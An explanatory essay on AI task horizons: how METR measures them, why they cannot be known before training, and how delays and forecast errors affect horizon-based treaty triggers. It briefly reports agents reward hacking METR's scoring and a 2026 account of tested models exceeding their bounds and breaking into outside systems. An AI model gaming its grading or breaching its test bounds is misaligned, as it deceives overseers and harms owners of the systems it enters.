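# Predicting AI task horizons before training versus measuring them after training

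## What is a task horizon, and why can it be measured only on a trained model?

A task horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can do, expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% task horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people and tested AI systems on the same tasks, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

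Testers can measure a task horizon only by setting tasks for a system that already exists. This is a problem for using horizons as a threshold in an international agreement, although their steady growth seems to make them a natural choice. Governments could agree that nobody trains more capable systems once horizons reach, say, a month of human work, but to keep a system from passing that threshold, they would have to act before its developer finished making it.

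A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining short jobs doesn't make a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

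### How the number is calculated

METR first times human professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which for three attempts is the cube root of their times multiplied together. One very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. The tasks in the 2025 paper ranged from one second of human work to 30 hours. Picking a shell script out of a list of four files takes a person three seconds, writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator takes eight hours. For 21 of the 169 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no human timings and used researchers' estimates.

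These professionals start each task without prior context, so a "two-hour" task is one that takes a competent newcomer two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that on a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. The agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance.

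The last step joins the two sets of data. Agents succeed less often as the human time gets longer, and the fall is fairly regular if time is on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the data. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β may be, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls off on either side.

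Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suite has five tasks and an agent tries each one six times. Four people attempt the middle task. Three finish, in 90, 120 and 160 minutes, and one gives up. The human time for this task is the geometric mean of the three successful times, 120 minutes, and the failed attempt is excluded. Human times for the other four tasks are calculated in the same way.

| Human time | Agent's successes in six runs | Success rate |
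|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 5 | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 33% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 17% |

With h at two hours and β at 1, the curve passes through all five points exactly, which never happens with real data. The 50% horizon is two hours. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of a quarter of h, or 30 minutes. No task in the suite takes 30 minutes, so this figure comes from the curve, as every published horizon does.

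If the curve is flatter, with β at 0.6, the 50% horizon stays at two hours but the 80% horizon drops to about 12 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons also varies among real agents. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the ratio can be larger. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, gives GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of December 2025, a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 66 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months later, has a 50% horizon twice as long, at about 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

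An agent with a given 50% horizon can have very different success rates on tasks of about that length. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agreement would have to specify the success rate, the task suite and the agent's set-up, and we assume here that it does.

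### Why a model has no horizon before training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Training starts from random values. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In the later phase, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and adjusts the weights to make behavior that earned a reward more likely. Reinforcement learning used to be a minor part of training. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by late 2025 developers were using it to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model, and that the gains had come largely without larger training runs.

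During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it much like the finished model.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, differs from a task horizon because a developer can estimate it with simple arithmetic before training. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and do useful work 40% of the time would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Developers have to make this kind of estimate before booking the chips, so an inspector could in principle ask to see it before the run starts.

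Nobody can calculate a model's horizon before training. The human times, t, are available in advance because METR collects them once and reuses them for each model. But h and β are estimated from one agent's successes and failures, and that agent doesn't exist before training. Running the random weights that training starts from would produce only noise, with no successes to fit a curve to. Researchers can predict a horizon from earlier models or from compute, but only a test of the trained model can show whether the prediction was right.

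Having a model's weights is not enough to measure its horizon, because the model must also be able to use tools. In 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold through which a model calls its tools. The 2025 paper does give GPT-2 a horizon of two seconds, but Kwa and colleagues could measure it only because they had written a special set of one-step tasks lasting 30 seconds or less. A checkpoint from early in pretraining would pose the same difficulty as these finished models. One from late in training may be a capable agent, but it is harder to say how far testers can trust a horizon measured on it.

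### How METR takes a measurement

To measure a model, METR's staff first need access to it. If the model is not yet public, they set up access controls and deal with faults in an unfamiliar interface. If anyone can download its weights, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because the tasks are private and a leak would spoil them.

The next step is elicitation, which means choosing tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it, and corrects failures unrelated to its ability. Keeping the development set separate from the test tasks is sensible, because adjusting the agent on the test tasks would inflate the result.

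The main test then uses a larger set of tasks. The agent attempts each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all, and each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the agent may process. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task in 2025. METR says the six runs per task should take about a day in total, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart runs.

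The results are then checked for reward hacking, since agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting how it is scored rather than by doing it. METR searches for this with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several reviewers examine the suspicious runs and correct the scores where needed. Staff also check whether the agent had a large enough budget, since an agent that runs out partway can look weaker than it is. They fit the curve only after these checks.

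The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and little of that time is computing. If the runs take a day and the rest goes on set-up, repairs and human review, more chips would shorten the process only slightly. METR says it is working to speed things up.

That is also the time for one model that METR chose to measure. METR does not promise to cover every notable release, and when it last revised its list, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. An agreement would need a testing body with a duty to measure every model within its scope and the right to do so before release, because it could not rely on a small nonprofit's spare capacity.

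### Where measurement stood in November 2026

For most of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best agents reliably. Testers need tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it solves to estimate its horizon, and by the spring the best agents failed few of the tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quoted David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". That March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the correction alone cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with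 its task suite.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

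*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information, a technology news outlet, for the claims that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the ceiling of the old suite. Both figures are second-hand, and the work-week figure is imprecise and has no success rate or confidence interval. They are good enough for rough arithmetic but not for a legal threshold.

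Horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, and a little more than threefold if they double every seven. Both press accounts give the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, which is too short. The 2025 paper estimated 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) for the whole period from 2019, and 143 days for the models of 2024 alone. So the reported pace has increased by more than the press accounts imply.

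The growth rate of task horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues (2025) explained that if a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, so the slope of the trend changes little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, supports this. It reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. This is one pseudonymous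 author's analysis, with code written mostly by AI, and it does not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time too. Still, the uncertainty in horizons is a problem for triggers, because a trigger has to be set at a specific horizon length.

Multiplying human time by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose little between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line, which is reassuring for limits set at many hours, as long as the pattern holds for tasks longer than those in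 the data.

METR's suite has consisted mainly of self-contained software problems that a program can grade. The November update tested the models on work that requires judgment, and they did badly. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A work-week horizon therefore refers to a week of well-specified technical work with a checkable answer, and a model that reaches it may be far from able to do a week of a researcher's work.

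### What a trigger could require

A horizon trigger is a rule that halts or bars AI training once a measured or forecast horizon reaches a set length. No treaty or draft treaty is known to contain one, so its details are undecided. The most important detail is what a developer must do once the horizon reaches that length. The rule could require the developer to withhold the model from release, to not start the next training run, or to stop a run already under way, and each would require very different measurements.

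A ban on releasing models above a certain horizon fits METR's procedure best, because testers can run the finished model and a test of one or two weeks only delays the release. But by then the developer can use the model internally and thieves can copy its weights, so a ban on release fails if the agreement is meant to prevent such models from being built at all.

Under a rule that can bar the next training run, a regulator measures model A and, if A's horizon is too long, forbids the developer to begin training model B. The regulator doesn't need to know B's horizon. The rule works if developers train one model at a time and wait for each result. If B's training starts while testers are still measuring A, the ban comes too late.

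A regulator who wants to stop a training run needs an estimate of that model's task horizon while there is still time to act. METR's procedure cannot provide one for an unfinished model, so the regulator has to rely on a forecast or on a test of a checkpoint.

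## How far past the limit could a model be by the time it is measured?

Suppose an agreement limits the 50% horizon to one month of human work, and officials may halt training only when testers measure a model above that. Testers measure model A at just under a month, so officials can't halt training. Two months after finishing A, its developer starts training model B, which takes three months. Testing B takes two weeks, and officials need a little over two weeks to check the result and order the halt.

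By then, six months have passed since the developer finished A, and B has existed for the last month. B may be far above the limit. How far depends on how long the delay was and how fast horizons grew during it.

### What the delay consists of

The delay in this invented case has four parts: the time between the last measured model and the start of the next run, the run itself, the test, and the decision to halt. The first two determine how much better B is than A. B doesn't change during the test and the decision because its weights are fixed, but other developers keep training, so the best model in existence may keep improving until the halt.

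Nobody has run such a system, but METR's public list of horizons gives some idea of how old the latest measurement can get. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it to the list at least five weeks later, on 4 February 2026. In January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still had the longest horizon on the list, although GPT-5.2 turned out to have a longer one. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, and the list had no newer entry when Metavert read its data almost five months later, on 6 October.

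A testing body with a legal duty to measure every model should be able to do better if it knows which models exist. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, so testers who saw only released models would have missed all three.

The test itself can be fairly quick. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release that September. In that time it ran only five tasks rather than the full suite, and it called the evaluation preliminary.

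There is no record of how long officials would take to decide. Two weeks would be quick if the developer disputed the measurement, and developers would often have grounds to do so. In a January note, METR (2026) put the usual error of its measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, and said the error was larger for recent models.

### How much horizons grow in that time

If horizons double every d months, a delay of L months contains L/d doublings, and each one multiplies the horizon by two. Over the delay, a horizon of H therefore grows to

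H × 2^(L/d)

If the last measured model was just under the limit, the next one could have a task horizon 2^(L/d) times the limit by the time it is measured. The table gives this multiple for the 3.6-month doubling time that the press reported in November 2026 and for the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

| Delay | Doubling time 3.6 months | Doubling time 7 months |
|---|---|---|
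| 1 month | 1.2 times the limit | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 3.3 times |

With a six-month delay and the faster doubling time, an agreement meant to stop at a one-month horizon could end up with a model with a horizon of more than three months. This is the worst case. If A's measured horizon had been half the limit, the halt would come at 1.6 times the limit instead of 3.2. But nobody can arrange for models to land far below the limit, so an agreement that has to hold every time must plan for one that lands just under it.

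The growth factor for a whole delay is the product of the factors for its parts. In the invented case, with a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.47 during the two-month wait and 1.78 during the three-month run, but only 1.09 during the two weeks of testing and 1.11 during the decision, for a total of 3.2. If horizons doubled every seven months, testing would add less than 5% instead of about 9%.

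Faster testing therefore helps very little. Cutting the test from two weeks to one would reduce the overshoot by about 4%, while halving the five-month gap between measured models would reduce the part of the overshoot caused by that gap by 38%, from 2.6 times to 1.6. A testing body would gain most by measuring every model as soon as its developer finishes it, including models the developer doesn't plan to release. This would help less if a developer put everything into one long training run, because there would be no finished model to test until the end.

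The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, both over the delay and at every horizon length. The second assumption is doubtful because Fithian found the steps to be uneven, and nobody knows whether the steadier pattern he found at longer horizons continues up to a month of work.

### Where the trigger has to sit

To keep horizons below a limit D, the agreement needs a trigger at some lower horizon T, chosen so that models are still within the limit when the delay is over. Setting T × 2^(L/d) equal to D and solving for T gives

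T = D / 2^(L/d)

The gap between T and D is the warning margin. In calendar time, the margin is as long as the delay. With a six-month delay, developers may have to stop up to six months before they would have reached the limit, and they can reasonably complain that the agreement forbids models it was not meant to prevent.

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. With a six-month delay and a 3.6-month doubling time, the trigger for a one-month limit is 160 divided by 3.2, or about 50 hours. Other assumptions move it a long way:

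| Doubling time | Trigger with a 3-month delay | With a 6-month delay | With a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 119 hours | 88 hours | 49 hours |
| 3.6 months | 90 hours | 50 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 months | 57 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |

The best models reportedly have horizons close to 50 hours. Press reports give a figure of a work week, or about 40 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who inferred it from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than from timed tasks. Neither number is a proper measurement. But if 40 hours is right, horizons would pass 50 hours about five weeks later on the 3.6-month trend, so an agreement with a one-month limit would need to take effect almost immediately.

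Naam himself thinks such estimates greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and some evidence supports him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on those tasks. Part of the difference from 40 hours may arise because METR times newcomers to a task, who can take many times as long as people who know the code, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for its own researchers.

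A limit of 160 hours on METR's tasks would stop AI well before it could do a month of a researcher's actual work, so an agreement meant only to prevent the latter could stop it later. Growth would still be a concern, because OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam replies that progress at 80% success was much slower than forecasts implied.

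### If horizons start doubling every two months

If task horizons doubled every two months, the trigger for a one-month (160-hour) limit would be 20 hours. The reported frontier is already twice that, so it would be too late to set the trigger there. A developer with a 40-hour model today would have a 320-hour model in six months, twice the limit.

It would be worse to set the trigger at 50 hours based on the old trend and then find that the trend had changed. After six months, horizons would have grown from 50 hours to about 400, or ten weeks of work. Only the ratio of L to d matters, so the 50-hour trigger would still be safe if the delay fell to about 3.3 months, but in the invented case the training run alone takes three months.

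Nobody has reported a two-month doubling time as the trend. Going from 3.6 months to two would take nearly as large a speed-up as going from seven months to 3.6. AI systems that help with AI research could cause such a speed-up, but the evidence so far is mixed. Mother Jones reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. An agreement that assumes 3.6 months should at least specify how its trigger would change if that figure turned out to be wrong.

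### One real step

Two successive Anthropic models can be used to check the formula. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, in February 2026. METR gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in its January table. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, 2.25 times as long.

The 320-minute figure predates METR's March 2026 correction, so it is not quite comparable with the later figure. METR had first published 4 hours and 49 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December. Metavert reads the corrected data as about 4.9 hours. Twelve hours is 2.4 times that.

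Over two and a half months, the formula gives growth by a factor of 1.6 if horizons double every 3.6 months and 1.3 if they double every seven. Starting from 4.9 hours, that gives a predicted horizon of 7.9 or 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6. The 12-hour estimate is about 1.5 times the higher prediction. At the rate implied by this single step, horizons would double in a little under two months.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. Both predictions lie within the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6. A comparison between two models is somewhat more reliable than either model's figure alone, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but METR says the improvement is small.

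Even a perfect measurement placing Opus 4.6 above the trend line wouldn't show that the trend was wrong, because individual models fall on both sides of the line. Some releases are a larger improvement than others, and the time between them varies. A trigger calculated from steady growth alone would fail whenever the next model was an unusually large improvement.

The warning margin has to cover these jumps too. If j is how far above the trend a single model might land, the trigger becomes

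T = D / (j × 2^(L/d))

With j at 1.5, roughly the value implied by the Opus step, the trigger for a one-month limit falls from 50 hours to 34, already below the reported frontier. But one step is a poor basis for choosing j. A regulator would do better to use all the measured models and choose a value that covers the distance from the trend for, say, 19 out of 20 of them.

The trigger also has to allow for measurement error. If testers can underestimate a model by a factor of two, a model measured at just under 50 hours may really have a horizon of 100 hours, and its successor six months later would be at about 320. Allowing for this error alone would put the trigger at 25 hours. But some of the apparent jumps between models are themselves measurement error, so dividing by both factors in full would count part of the problem twice.

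An error that affects all models equally matters less. The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would not change the ratio between trigger and limit, as long as the agreement defined both on the same task suite. It would still matter for choosing the limit, because with an error of that size, 160 measured hours might correspond to 70 real hours or to 370.

### Why the delay matters before release

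Overshooting the limit matters even if the model is never released, because a finished model is already usable and could do harm. The developer is usually the first to use it. Anthropic completed the first of its three unreleased models in July 2026, more than three months before METR published its findings in November. Its staff were using unreleased models to help with their research.

Internal use can also make the original calculation wrong. If a model speeds up the research that leads to its successor, the doubling time shortens during the delay that the margin has to cover.

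A finished model can also be stolen. A thief who copies its weights can run the model on their own computers without training anything, so theft gives other states or groups a model above the limit without the large training run that inspectors would be looking for. Halting the developer's next run does not affect the copy. Officials could order the developer to delete the weights, but that works only if they know where every copy is.

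Developers know about this risk. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their own successors), Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. This kind of commitment has the same timing problem as a horizon trigger. The company has to notice that it is approaching that point early enough to finish the security work. If it notices late, the models that most need protecting will already be on its servers without that security.

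The model's own behavior is a further danger. In several incidents in 2026, AI models under test went beyond the bounds their developers had set and broke into outside computer systems. Testing a model above the limit is therefore risky in itself, and a horizon trigger requires such testing.

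## Can the next model's horizon be forecast from earlier models?

A regulator who can't test an unfinished model can estimate its task horizon from earlier models. The longest task horizons have grown fairly steadily since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend to the date when the next model is due. Published forecasts made a few weeks ahead have missed by a factor of about 1.5, and those made a year ahead by nearly four, usually because the forecaster expected slower progress.

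### Extending the trend

The forecaster plots each frontier model as a point, with its release date along the bottom and its 50% horizon up the side on a logarithmic scale. On that scale a constant doubling time gives a straight line:

log₂(h) = a + x / d

where h is the horizon, x is the release date in months, d is the doubling time in months, and a is the height of the line at date zero. The usual way to fit the line, least squares, chooses the a and d that make the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. To make a forecast, the forecaster puts a future date in for x.

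The forecast also depends on which models it includes. In its January 2026 update, METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend line starts. The table shows the horizon each one projects for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, starting from METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
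|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 58 hours |

After only ten months, the longest forecast is 3.7 times the shortest. The press figure of about 40 hours for Astra falls between the values in the lower two rows and implies a doubling time of about 105 days.

Growth sped up around 2024, so a trend line fitted to models since 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one. A line with a later start date follows the recent pace but relies on fewer models. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in its fit since 2023, but gave no interval for its fit since 2024. An agreement that uses these forecasts would have to fix the start date in advance, because a developer who wants a run approved would argue for 2019, which gives a lower forecast.

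The forecast also depends on the tasks used to measure horizons. On METR's older suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper for the same models.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, METR's 2025 report had already noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. The post concluded that the update confirmed the faster pace. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when the press reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

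The line also uses release dates, while a regulator cares about when training ends. If a developer finishes training a model three months before releasing it, the forecaster should read the line three months after training ends. At 3.6 months per doubling, this correction multiplies the forecast by 1.8.

### Whether the line is straight

If AI systems speed up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before, and the line would bend upward. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four shapes to METR's data up to GPT-5.2. All four matched the measured horizons about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a one-month horizon:

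| Shape of the trend | Average date for one month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic curve | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Curve that levels off | Almost never | |

The dates seem to refer to a calendar month of about 730 hours. A working month of 160 hours would come sooner. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slightly bent power law would probably best fit the models since 2019.

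The choice of curve matters less for a regulator than these dates suggest. The curves are similar for past models and diverge gradually, so their forecasts differ much less for a model due in five months than for 2028.

Forecasters who expected an upward bend have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included an upward-bending curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached about 66 minutes, so the scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of about 3.6.

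The best evidence for a bend since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

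In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A forecaster who applies the frontier's doubling time to a developer that is catching up will underestimate the horizon of its next model, even if the frontier's doubling time stays constant.

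### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single ability score. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The method also estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

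A forecaster converts the score into a horizon by fitting a line to the logarithm of the horizon against the score, using models that have both. Naam's rule of thumb from this fit is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model ten points above another should have an 80% horizon about four times as long.

The rule also converts growth in the index into a doubling time. Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, those rates give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. Both are close to the doubling times from METR's data, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the five-point rule was itself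 fitted to METR's horizons.

One forecaster tried the method in February 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index, kept ten that test agents or difficult reasoning, and fitted the line to eight models that METR had already measured. The fit predicted a horizon for Codex close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, and a horizon for Opus much longer than the 7.9 hours they expected.

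The high Opus figure came largely from one benchmark of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering scores, and personally guessed 8.25 hours for Codex and 8.7 for Opus.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores. Adding the model lowered the method's difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised its estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest predicted horizon, at 11 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so the forecaster had been wrong to discount the first result in this case.

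A model's horizon can also differ from what its place on the index would suggest. In May 2026, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm, but Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the ECI trend. A prediction from the index would presumably have been lower than METR's measurement.

Predicting horizons from benchmarks has a more basic limit for an agreement, because a model must exist before anyone can score it. After training, the method can save testers time, since companies publish benchmark scores on release day and METR's measurements take a week or more. Before training, a forecaster would first have to predict the model's ECI score from the index's trend and then convert it to a horizon, so the forecast would include errors from both steps.

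### How published forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast uses METR's trend, in which the 50% horizon doubles every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend that METR published the next month gives 3.3 hours for February 2026, but METR measured Opus 4.6, released that month, at 12 hours. Growing from one hour to 12 in a year requires doubling every 3.3 months. The interval around the Opus 4.6 measurement is wide, but even its lower end, five hours, is above the forecast.

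In January 2026, another forecaster gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but the forecaster went higher because recent growth might be faster. The horizon reported in the press for Astra had already passed 24 hours by the autumn. Extrapolating from the 89-day doubling time overestimated the horizon, giving 58 hours for September against the reported 40.

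The largest miss was for a different kind of horizon. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Think Fast* measured how long a task they can do without this, using data up to April 2026. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Extrapolating backward from those two points gives about three minutes for September 2026.

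That September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's time horizon without a written chain of thought (CoT) between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The low end already exceeds the forecast for 2028, and the likely range includes the forecast for the end of the decade.

Astra's estimated horizon depends heavily on assumptions, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks. A fit to the suite's short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra nearly mastered gave nine minutes, which is still above the forecast for 2028.

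| Forecast | Time ahead | Forecast horizon | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter followers' guess for Opus 4.6 | Weeks | 7.9 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 |
| Benchmark-based guess for Opus 4.6 | Weeks | 8.7 hours | 12 hours | 1.4 |
| *Think Fast*, without written reasoning | 5 months | 3 minutes | About 19 minutes | 6 |
| METR's trend since 2024, from Opus 4.5 | 10 months | 58 hours | About 40 hours | 0.7 |
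| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | Under a year | 4 hours | 66 minutes | 0.3 |
| Median forecast of January 2026 | Up to a year | 24 hours | About 40 hours so far | 1.7 |
| METR's seven-month trend, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 months | 3.3 hours | 12 hours | 3.7 |

Seven forecasts are too few for a reliable error rate, and they aren't independent, because three of the five that were too low concern the same model. A regulator also can't correct for past errors by always raising new forecasts, because the two forecasts that assumed the fastest growth were too high.

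### Which errors matter over the length of a training run

A trend forecast multiplies a starting horizon by a growth factor, which depends on the doubling time. An error in the starting horizon shifts every forecast by the same percentage, while an error in the doubling time compounds as the forecast extends further ahead.

If a forecast assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and the true one is 10% shorter, the forecast will be 12% too low at six months and 40% too low at two years. That 10% difference is larger than any change in doubling time across the variations in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The systematic error in human times considered in the same reanalysis would make both forecasts wrong by a factor of 2.3. Over the few months of a training run, uncertainty about the current frontier horizon matters more than this much uncertainty about its growth rate.

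Statisticians can't simply correct the starting horizon, because they disagree on whether a correction should raise or lower it. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts raised horizons. METR estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

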